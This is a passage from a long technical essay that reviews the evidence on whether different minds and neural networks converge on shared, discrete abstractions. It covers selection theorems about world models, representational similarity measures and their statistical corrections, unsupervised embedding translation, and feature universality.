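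One commenter defended the hypothesis by asking what counts as nature in this example. If only the board counts, all four categories are unnatural because they come from the scoring rules. This seems right, since the board resets at random, so the colour of one square gives no information about another and there is no redundant information for a natural latent to capture. Real environments have much more structure, so we can't conclude from the game that minds would fail to converge there. But the game is a counterexample to the general claim that correct reasoning that takes little computation always uses natural abstractions.

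If, as Wentworth holds, values only select from a list of abstractions that the environment fixes, researchers could draw up that list before looking at any agent's goals. There are about 34 billion ways to divide the squares of the six-by-six board into two groups, and for each there is a scoring rule that would reward it. If the list contained all of them, goals alone would determine which one an agent used.

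A preference for simplicity might shorten the list. Changing the preferred colour of 18 squares, one at a time, turns the first agent's scoring rule into the second's, but many of the rules in between reward ragged shapes that take a longer program to describe. If the rule differs from "top half" by a single square, an agent under strong pressure to keep its descriptions short may do better to use "top half" and lose one point. Its categories would then stay the same through several small changes in its goal before changing suddenly. Training one agent for each intermediate rule would test this. If the agents' categories drifted smoothly from halves to rims, that would count against Wentworth's view.

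*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position about living things, arguing that there is typically no ground-truth way for an animal to represent the state of its surroundings because the right way depends on its current goals. Animals with different goals may still need many of the same facts, so their representations could overlap, but the argument gives no reason to expect a fixed set of abstractions.

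Two further replies are about agents whose goals are more varied or harder to foresee than those in the game. In the earlier conversation, Wentworth considered a board game whose players learn how to win only late in the game, and until then do best to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. He argued that real agents are often in this position, so they should learn many abstractions before they know which they will need, and be able to pick up others quickly. A commenter on the 2024 post suggested that any environment has a small number of "levers" that control its long-term conditions, and that agents with very different long-term goals will all want to control them. Both replies predict that agents that learn their goals late or have varied goals will share more concepts than agents that each have one fixed goal. This would probably make little difference in the pixel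 game, because an agent that didn't yet know its scoring rule could learn how the cursor works but would have no reason to think in halves or rims.

Another commenter proposed putting both agents on the same board. The second agent would then keep undoing the first agent's work on the 18 of 36 squares where they disagree, which are the rim squares in the top half and the middle squares in the bottom half. If the first agent is capable enough, the easiest way for it to predict this interference is to learn "rim" and "middle". The commenter called this a clean counterexample to the post's claim that agents need similar goals to converge on similar abstractions.

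This counterexample is good and easy to test. Researchers could train the first agent with and without a rival, then look for the rival's categories inside it. If they were missing even though the agent predicted its rival well, the reply would be wrong. But the reply depends on one agent's goals being part of the other's environment. An AI system that deals with people would therefore have a reason to learn human categories, but that reason wouldn't apply to two minds that never meet.

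### The honeybee dance

A honeybee returning from flowers dances in the hive to show other bees where the food is, and the form of the dance depends on how far away the flowers are. The post gives the dance for flowers about 40 metres away as an example of an abstraction that is useful to bees and not to us. A defender might reply that people can learn what the dance means, so it is evidence for the hypothesis. The post argues that people learned it only because some of them set out to understand bees, and that even they needed years of study. If minds share abstractions only when one deliberately studies the other, "converge" is a misleading word.

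That is a fair complaint about the convergence claim, but the case supports the learnability claim, since people learned the bees' concept once they had a use for it. A commenter also distinguished distance, which is probably natural, from the particular distance at which bees switch dance forms, which may matter only to bees.

Even the bees' concept of distance differs slightly from ours. Biologists have found that bees judge how far they have flown largely by how much scenery moves past them, and that after flying through a short, narrow, patterned tunnel, they dance as if they had travelled many times further. In ordinary flight over similar terrain, image motion increases with distance, so their concept translates well into ours, but the tunnel produces far more image motion over the same distance. Two minds may therefore appear to share a concept until someone tests them in conditions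 that neither usually meets.

### From four provisos to one about capability

The 2024 post argues that the hypothesis becomes nearly trivial if it covers only minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. Wentworth keeps only the condition about surroundings and replaces the other three with a requirement that the minds be generally capable. His version avoids triviality only if general capability forces a mind to have a particular internal structure. The post suggested trying to prove a result of this kind.

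### Selection theorems

Wentworth calls such results selection theorems. They derive what a system must contain from the fact that evolution, training or a market has selected it for doing well at something. An early attempt was the good regulator theorem of 1970, usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. An agent can meet this condition by always doing the same thing, which requires no model of the environment.

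Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the state completely and doesn't act at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

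*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" in several senses. Here it means an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. The theorem is that anyone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

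With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps.

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. Its goal is to push the door ten times and win a bet, made in advance, that the door will open either at most k times or more than k times. For k = 2, "more than two" has a 62% chance, so a good agent chooses that. For k = 3, "at most three" has a 65% chance, so it switches. The switch shows that the door opens about three times in ten, and the agent couldn't have switched at the right place without information about the door somewhere in its policy (its rule for choosing actions). The proof needs only a small set of goals like this one.

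Richens and colleagues also proved that long-term goals are essential. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the very next step, its policy puts no useful limits on P. Agents with moderate abilities may lack accurate estimates for rare events, which fits Wentworth's expectation that weaker minds know only part of what stronger ones do. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered good models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, and the average error fell roughly as 1/√n.

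### Why a world model is not a set of abstractions

The recovery procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would recover the same world model from an agent that stored all its choices in a lookup table and one that computed the same choices with a short program. The theorem therefore can't show which abstractions an agent uses, or whether it uses any. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it.

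The researcher also supplies the list of states. For a gas, a complete list would include every arrangement of its atoms, and a model of how each arrangement leads to the next would be the opposite of an abstraction. A real mind couldn't hold such a model and must leave out most of the world, but the theorem doesn't determine which parts. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) addresses this more realistic case by measuring how much information about the environment a policy contains. Two policies could contain the same amount of information about different facts.

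### Extensions to senses and tasks

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world. The extension covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. Because the goals have no deadline, such an agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. Its only real decision is the bet at the start, and to bet well it has to know how often the door opens, even if it can never see the result.

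The goals in this proof are about the real state of the world. Cifuentes notes that if they were about the agent's observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. In the two-camera example, an agent that reliably fills a room with blue objects needs information about blue even if its camera is black-and-white, while an agent whose goals concern only the camera's picture may not. Different senses are therefore less of an obstacle to convergence when goals are about the world, but the theorem doesn't explain how an agent could learn what it can't observe.

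*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that do well across many changes to the environment, rather than across many goals. Such agents must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that this requires strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in a fixed world, where an agent can achieve any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous events caused the other. The environments a mind has had to cope with may therefore matter as much as its range of goals.

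*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) contains the theorem closest to the convergence claim. Each agent bets on future observations, and its memory is a summary of everything it has seen so far. If two histories call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that remembers them as the same must lose on at least one. Nayebi proves that, under some technical conditions, two agents that do almost perfectly on the same bets, and remember only the distinctions those bets require, must have memories that are the same except for how their states are labelled.

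For example, suppose several agents watch three flips of a coin drawn from a red bag and three flips of a coin drawn from a blue bag. Each bag held one coin biased toward heads and one biased toward tails. An agent that bets only on the next red flip has to remember whether the red coin has shown more heads or more tails, and a minimal agent remembers nothing else. Any two minimal agents that bet only on red therefore remember the same thing. A minimal agent that bets only on blue has nothing in its memory in common with theirs, although it saw the same flips.

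Nayebi accepts this consequence and writes that "necessity is task-relative". The theorem supports *Abstractions are not Natural* about as much as it supports Wentworth, because it derives shared memories from shared tasks. Wentworth could reply that generally capable agents face nearly all the same tasks. If the bets covered everything predictable, all minimal agents would have to remember everything relevant to those bets, so they would agree. But a limited mind could do this only if there were little to remember, so the argument relies on the environment claim. It also requires agents to be close to minimal, which limited memory makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

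### An experiment that changes only the goal

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), Letcher, Fellows and colleagues tested whether agents with different goals learn the same world model. They used MountainCar, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent trained on four goals about the car's position, and another on four goals about its velocity. The agents had no explicit model of the car and learned only Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each state, for each goal.

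To extract a world model from these, Letcher and colleagues used the fact that an action's value should equal the reward in the next state plus the slightly discounted value of being there. A learning agent normally adjusts its values to fit what happens in the world. The researchers instead kept the values fixed and adjusted a guess about the world until it fitted them. A single goal may not be enough for this. In a maze, for example, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the values can't show which of them an action leads to. Adding a second goal that is closer to one square than the other can distinguish them. The researchers proved that in worlds with chance events, guaranteeing a unique model generally requires as many goals as there are states, though far fewer worked in several of their experiments.

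The models from the two MountainCar agents were nearly identical. The normalised squared difference between them was 0.00017, while their error compared with the real physics was about 42 times larger, at about 0.0072. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models, and this result is direct evidence for that.

The factor of 42 also shows that the world can't be the only reason the two models match. If their errors were independent, the models would differ from each other by about twice as much as either differed from the truth. Instead, they had almost the same errors, which must come from something else they had in common. That could be the learning algorithm both agents used or the method the researchers used to extract both models.

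In an experiment with a simulated two-jointed robot arm, agents were trained only to move the fingertip to four positions. The models extracted from them were still accurate enough to plan for particular joint velocities, which were not part of any training goal. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. So as agents become more capable, their models should become more accurate and therefore more alike, much as Wentworth predicts.

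But these are models of how given variables change, not abstractions that the agents chose for themselves. The full state of MountainCar is two numbers, position and velocity, and each is needed to predict the other, so an agent could leave out almost nothing. The two players of the pixel game could likewise agree completely about what the cursor does while one thinks in terms of halves and the other in terms of rims. A direct test would use a world too large for any agent to track in full, vary only the agents' goals, and compare what information each agent kept.

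## How similar the representations of different networks are

Unlike the MountainCar agents, networks that process photographs or text have to discard most of their input. Researchers have compared many such networks by their whole representations, meaning all the numbers a network computes for an input, rather than by individual features. The results are relevant to the convergence claim, but they depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

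### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so networks should become more alike as they get better at modeling either one. Wentworth's convergence claim allows two minds to pick different abstractions from the same list. This hypothesis goes further, because two networks with the same representation would share the whole list.

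Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks had more similar representations. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, they counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

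They also gave a mathematical argument, based on the logarithm of the ratio between how often two events occur together and how often they would do so by chance. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as chance predicts, so the logarithm is 2.3 bits. Some networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under idealised conditions, the best such network makes the similarity between two observations equal to this logarithm, apart from a constant. If a camera and a writer both record every event, each using a distinct symbol for each event, the events occur together equally often in both records, so networks that learn from either record arrive at the same similarities.

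The argument's weak point is its assumption that both records contain everything. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this assumption makes the two tables identical from the start. Huh and colleagues accept that the argument strictly holds only under this assumption, and that a photograph can hardly express a belief in free speech. They suggest that the information two inputs share limits how far their representations can agree. In October 2026 Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun offered a proof of convergence for another family of networks, called JEPAs, which learn by predicting one representation from another. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes that proof. The case for convergence therefore rests mainly on measurements.

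### Two measures on six items

Suppose three networks each place six items on a line, at these positions:

| Item | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| rose | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| tulip | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| car | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| truck | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Neighbour overlap is the fraction of an item's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all items. With k = 1, A and B score 1, because in both networks the cat is nearest the dog, the rose nearest the tulip and the car nearest the truck. A and C score 0.33, since only the cat and the truck keep the same nearest neighbour.

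Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the items at once. The researcher first subtracts the average position, which is 10.5 in all three networks, from each item's position. The researcher then multiplies the results for every pair of items, which gives a table of similarities for each network. The cat and dog have a similarity of −10.5 × −9.5 = 99.75 in A, but −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 in B. To compare two networks, the researcher multiplies the matching entries of their tables, adds up the products, and divides by a number that makes the score 1 when the tables are proportional. The score is 0.25 for A and B, and 0.84 for A and C. When each item has only one coordinate, as here, CKA equals the squared correlation between the items' positions in the two networks.

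The two measures therefore rank B and C in opposite orders, because B keeps A's pairs but rearranges them, while C keeps roughly the same arrangement but breaks up some pairs. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA. They preferred neighbour overlap, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### Correcting for the size of the networks

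Larger networks can score higher on similarity measures even if their representations are no more alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified width and depth as two reasons.

A network's width is the number of coordinates it uses to represent each item. Suppose two networks have six coordinates instead of one, and each represents every item with a separate coordinate. All pairs of items are then equally far apart and equally similar, so CKA between the two networks is 1, even if the researcher matches one network's cat with the other's truck. Wide networks come closer to this situation when there are few test items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the average CKA score under random matching. The score is the square root of the product of the two representations' effective dimensions (roughly,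 how many directions each one spreads over), divided by one less than the number of items. With 1,024 items and an effective dimension of 100 on each side, that is about 0.10. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k divided by one less than the number of items, whatever the width.

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. The highest score that arises by chance tends to be higher for deeper networks, because there are more pairs to compare. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

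To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture is matched with a random caption. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, find the highest score again, and repeat this many times. They set the threshold τ at the score that only 5% of these results exceed. They then convert the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below the threshold. Suppose a pair of large networks scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a pair of small networks scores 0.25 with a threshold of 0.05. The corrected scores are 0.13 and 0.21, so the small pair now scores higher. On unrelated random data, the raw scores rose with width and depth, while the corrected scores stayed at zero.

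Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image–text pairs as Huh and colleagues had. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language models' ranking by capability. After the correction, this correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another global measure. It stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. The correlation measures the trend in similarity, so it can be strong even when the networks have little in common.

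A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items also showed no agreement after the correction. The researchers concluded that as models improve, their representations become more alike in which items are near one another, but not in how near those items are. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern in a smaller comparison of video and language models.

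### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper used a global measure that ignores exact distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. In network A, the tree links cat to dog, dog to rose, rose to tulip, tulip to car, and car to truck. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share.

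On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap was always above chance after the shuffling correction, and it generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

You et al. then gave a shared link full credit only if its length matched in both networks, after adjusting for overall scale. When a 10% mismatch in length reduced a link's credit by about 60%, the average score fell to 39% of its original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. When a 1% mismatch reduced the credit by about as much, the scores fell to about 6%. Stricter rules can only lower the scores, so the fall by itself isn't surprising. The better evidence is that the rise with model size also flattened, which suggests that distances are not converging in larger models the way relations are.

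Shi and colleagues doubt that the tree result reflects global structure, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. For example, A and B share three of their five links, and all three join nearest neighbours. In the real models, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The other links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increase with model size.

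They also question whether the correction rules out global convergence. The highest CKA score and its threshold can come from different layers, and in some model families the threshold rises faster than the score. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and model size fell from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When the researchers instead fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. However, LLaMA-1 had only three sizes, too few for a trend in that family to be statistically significant.

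Even neighbour overlap depends on how the representations are processed before they are compared. Huh and colleagues trimmed unusually large values first. With this trimming, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models was 0.84, but without it the correlation was −0.92. So there is good evidence that vision and language models share some neighbours, and weaker evidence that they share more as they grow. Whether their global geometry is similar remains unsettled.

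Vision and language models evidently differ in the order of many distances, as well as in the distances themselves. Shi and colleagues prove that two training methods can produce networks that order distances the same way but stretch them differently, which could have explained the mismatch without any difference in order. But when they allowed for such a stretch between real vision and language models, it explained only about 0.1% or less of the mismatch beyond a straight-line fit.

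### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so an item's nearest neighbour was often not very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures. The overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With many more candidates, a vision model may match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to another car of the same make.

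Part of this fall comes from how similarity is measured. An item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,000, so the larger test depends on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues found a similar fall, and both groups found that the score stays fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of items. Both sets of results are consistent with the two kinds of model agreeing about broad categories but organising the details differently.

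Captions leave out many visual details, which could explain the disagreement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) compares this to correlating two noisy measurements, where noise hides some of the real relationship. But when Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a set of photographs, agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Even then, it was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models, measured by how the models ranked all the distances. Different vision models agreed with each other about the fine details, as did different language models, so the details are not simply noise.

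The trend for more capable language models to agree more with vision models may also have slowed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When capability was measured by scores on reasoning and general knowledge, the older trend predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than a simple average did. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by tests closer to predicting the next word.

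These findings are stronger evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than against Wentworth's. Wentworth's convergence claim requires networks to share only coarse summaries. Two networks that both separate cars from trucks could share the concept of a car even if they order the cars differently. But we would also expect networks to learn broad categories from the people who choose and label the pictures, so agreement on those categories doesn't tell us whether it comes from the world or from those people.

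### Translating without matched examples

A stronger test is to translate one network's representations into another's using only the shapes of the two clouds of points, without any examples of which points correspond. This would be impossible for network A. Reversing the line leaves the gaps between the six items unchanged, so their shape doesn't distinguish the cat from the truck. Translation can succeed only if the two clouds are irregular in the same way.

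Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text encoders, networks that turn a passage into a list of numbers (an embedding) for purposes such as search. Their system, vec2vec, maps the embeddings into a common space using an adapter for each encoder and a translator that all the encoders share. In one test with 8,192 candidate texts, the translated embedding was closest to the correct text 99% of the time, and the correct text's average rank was 1.19. Without translation, its average rank was about 4,169, roughly what guessing would give.

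The average cosine similarity between the translations and the true embeddings was 0.80, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A standard method for matching clouds of points reached 0.70 but almost never ranked the correct text first. A method can therefore get a fairly high average similarity by placing translations in roughly the right region, without identifying any particular text.

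This test used texts from the same collection as the training data. Later work found vec2vec unreliable. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reran it on ten translation tasks between text encoders and measured the fraction of wrong candidates that were closer to the translation than the right one, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Vec2vec scored at or near chance on five of the tasks, and its best score was 0.14. A newer method scored 0.0000 on nine tasks and 0.0002 on the tenth. The encoders therefore had enough shared structure, and the failures were mostly due to the translator. But results can vary between runs of the same method, and you can't tell which run was good without matched examples.

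*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) describes a simpler method that uses only linear maps and scored 0.0000 on eight of the ten tasks. Multiplying by a matrix is therefore enough to translate between these encoders' embeddings, so the encoders do not show the practically irreversible scrambling that Chan, Lang and Jenner describe. This fits the result in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* that the smallest linear models with similar predictions are related by nearly linear maps, although that result is about models of how a world responds to actions, and text encoders are not such models.

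Translating between pictures and text is harder. In *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026), vec2vec failed in all 105 test cases and mini-vec2vec failed in 94. A method that first built a consensus among many encoders of each kind failed in none. On average, it placed about 1% of wrong candidates closer than the right one. Pictures and text therefore share enough structure for a translator to match them roughly without example pairs, but finding that structure may require many networks.

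### Shared data and shared design

The main rival explanation is that the networks resemble one another because people made their data. Text encoders learn from human writing, much of it probably from the same websites, so a common layout could reflect how people write. Shuffling the captions shows that two networks agree more than they would by chance, but it doesn't test this explanation, because shared data could also produce that agreement.

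Agreement between models that learned from different types of data is better evidence, but pictures and text are not independent either, because people often choose to photograph and write about the same things. Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, notes in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design.

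Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained on captioned images had the representations most similar to those of language models. The similarity fell when these models were trained further to sort images into categories. Models trained on images alone also had representations more similar to those of language models than chance would predict, so captions can't fully explain the similarity.

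Huh and colleagues also ran a small test with colours that avoids some of the overlap. They counted how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in photographs, and took the representations of 20 colour words from language models. Both gave roughly the same arrangement of colours. Writers have little influence on which pixels lie side by side, so this supports the explanation that the similarity comes from the world. But the test covers a single property with few dimensions, and people chose what to photograph.

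Networks may also have similar representations because they share a design. An earlier comparison found that untrained language models can score higher on CKA than trained ones. Shuffling may not remove this effect when both networks receive the same inputs, because even an untrained network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Shared design is less likely to explain agreement between representations of pictures and captions, since two photographs with similar pixels need not have similar captions. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that suit the available hardware, both of which could make networks more alike.

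The measured similarity also depends on the test items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the similarity, because a representation depends on both the model and its input. Almost any competent network will separate cats, roses and trucks, but a test on a hundred kinds of rose would be more demanding.

### Models of molecules and materials

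Scientific models can be used to check whether networks also form similar representations of data that people neither wrote nor photographed. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some received the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others received protein sequences or chemical formulas written as strings of characters. Many of the models that use atomic positions had learned to predict energies and forces that were calculated with quantum mechanics.

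On small molecules, models that read strings agreed with models that use atomic positions, and the best scores were higher than any Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models. Agreement between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was nearly twice as strong. The small molecules were close to their lowest energy, where a molecule's string nearly determines the arrangement of its atoms. The two inputs therefore contained much the same information, which is the condition under which Huh and colleagues expect convergence.

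The better a materials model predicted energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. Shared training data could explain part of this trend. Models trained on the test collection would tend to be more accurate on it, and they might also resemble the best model because it was trained on the same collection. But the trend also appeared within families of similar models, where this explanation is weaker.

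MACE-OFF, a model for small molecules, predicted their energies well, but its representations had little in common with those of the other good models. It seems to be a counterexample to the claim that capable networks converge, but it may be capable only within a narrow range, since one of those other models did much better on a broader set of chemical tests. This fits Wentworth's proviso that convergence requires general abilities. The reasoning isn't circular, because the broader tests measured ability separately from similarity.

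On familiar inputs, training data strongly influenced the models' representations. Two models with different designs but the same training data resembled each other more than two models with the same design but different training data. Weaker models often captured almost entirely different information. If the structure of matter were enough to make today's models converge, training data should have mattered less.

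Edamadaka and colleagues then gave the materials models larger and more varied molecules, unlike anything most of the models had been trained on. Nearly all performed poorly, yet they captured almost the same information. Their representations had lost features needed to describe the new molecules, and what remained depended more on the network's design than on its training data. Agreement between near neighbours was lower than for familiar materials, but global agreement was higher. A researcher who looked only at a global score would therefore have concluded that the models converged more on the molecules they represented poorly.

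Similarity between networks doesn't by itself show that they have found the same structure, because they can also be similar when they have missed the same structure. Only a separate test of performance can distinguish the two cases. The study also doesn't provide the independent data that the convergence claim needs, since many of its models shared training datasets and had learned to predict the same quantity.

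### Why similar geometry does not show shared concepts

Even if researchers found two networks with exactly the same geometry and ruled out shared data, they would still not know whether the networks use the same concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported agreement may be spurious correlation unless something fixes what a representation is about. The shuffling test deals with correlations that arise by chance, but it doesn't show what either network's numbers stand for. To find that out, the paper suggests looking at the tasks for which a network uses them.

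Two networks could both place the six items exactly as network A does but divide the line differently. One could split it at 15 to separate living things from machines, and the other at 5 to separate animals from everything else. Their neighbour overlap and CKA would both be 1, because these scores depend on where the items are and not on where a later part of the network draws a boundary. A network might also carry information that no later part of it uses.

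Networks can also do the same thing but have different geometries. If a network stretches its representation in some direction, its output layer can shrink that direction again, so its answers stay the same. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to reproduce their inputs. Pairs trained with a penalty on large weights reliably met their standard for matching geometry once they had enough data, but no pair trained without the penalty met it, however much data the networks had. A low similarity score can therefore come from a detail of training, even if both networks have learned the same information.

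Similar geometry also can't support the discreteness claim. One network could store a gear's speed ω and temperature T, in suitable units, while another stores the mixtures (ω + T)/√2 and (ω − T)/√2. The mixtures are ω and T rotated by 45 degrees and reflected, so the distance between any two gears is the same in both networks. Neighbour overlap and CKA between the networks would therefore be perfect, although only the first has a separate coordinate for temperature.

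## Whether networks share individual features, and whether these are discrete

A feature is a single direction or component of a network's representation that stands for one property of the input. Researchers have to compare features to see which quantities a network represents separately. If different networks have the same features, that supports a much more specific form of the convergence claim. The discreteness claim is that these features are separate options, with no continuum between them.

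### Arguments for and against discreteness

Wentworth gave two main reasons to expect discreteness. One is his example of the page with six clumps of points, which clustering programs group in only a few ways. The other is that people can learn a word from a few examples, which would be hard if they had to distinguish endless slight variants of its meaning. If he is right, even an imprecise description of "tree" picks out the right concept, because no other natural abstraction is similar enough to be confused with it.

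The argument from word learning does not show that possible meanings are discrete. A few examples are enough to learn a word if it has few possible meanings, but they may also be enough if the possible meanings form a continuum with few dimensions. Suppose a child knows that "warm" means above some temperature, and that the cut-off lies in a range of 32 degrees. By asking each time whether the middle of the remaining range counts as warm, the child can find the cut-off to within one degree in five questions. The possible cut-offs still form a continuum, and two children could end up half a degree apart without noticing.

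A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post objected to discreteness with an example from image compression. If a program has to reproduce a picture of a dog using only 100 colours, with as little squared error as possible, a slight change to the picture should slightly change the best palette. The commenter suggested that concepts should likewise vary continuously with a mind's values, methods, training and senses. Wentworth answered that concepts would differ slightly within each grouping but would not vary continuously from one grouping to another.

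Either of them could be right, depending on the data. Suppose a program reduces grey pictures to two shades. If the pixels cover every brightness from 0 to 1 evenly, the best shades are 0.25 and 0.75, and the program divides the pixels at 0.5. If someone crops out the brightest part, leaving a range from 0 to 0.8, the best shades become 0.2 and 0.6 and the division moves to 0.4, and further crops would move it further. But if the pixels form two tight clumps at 0.1 and 0.7, the same crop changes nothing. Limited memory makes cases like the first more common. Another commenter noted that the best summary depends on what its user values when the summary is lossy, but not when it is lossless.

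A third exchange was about concepts that change with use. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height, but this changed after aeroplanes were invented. One reader took this as evidence that concepts depend on the tasks people need them for. Wentworth replied that only the definition had changed, because people are bad at defining their concepts and have to correct the definitions when new cases come up. That is plausible for "tree", since nobody decided that trees weren't trees when microscopes showed that wood is made of cells. It is harder to say what the unchanged concept of landownership was. And if every gradual change counts as only a change of definition, no word's history could be evidence against discreteness.

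A mind also has to choose which quantities to track. For a gear, it could track the speed ω and temperature T, or two mixtures of them. The theorems about redundant information don't determine this choice, so the evidence for discreteness has to come from the features that minds and networks actually use.

### Matching neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, an early attempt to compare networks feature by feature, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several image classifiers and tried to match their neurons one to one, one to several, and group to group. The last two kinds of matching allow for networks that hold the same information but divide it differently among their neurons. According to a summary in *Agent Embeddings* (2018), the networks reliably learned the same edge detectors in their early layers, but features closer to the meaning of an image sometimes differed. *Agent Embeddings*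 used the same method on small networks that balance a pole on a cart, and found that those that performed well had similar representations even though their actions differed.

Later evidence was also mixed. *Natural Abstractions* mentions that language models of different sizes consistently develop components that continue a repeated sequence, but that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. In such large networks, it's hard to know whether two unmatched neurons are really different or the matching method missed their similarity.

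### Networks that learn group operations

Researchers can avoid this difficulty with tasks simple enough for them to work out everything a network has learned. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, subject to a few conditions. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two members, a and b, and must output their combination.

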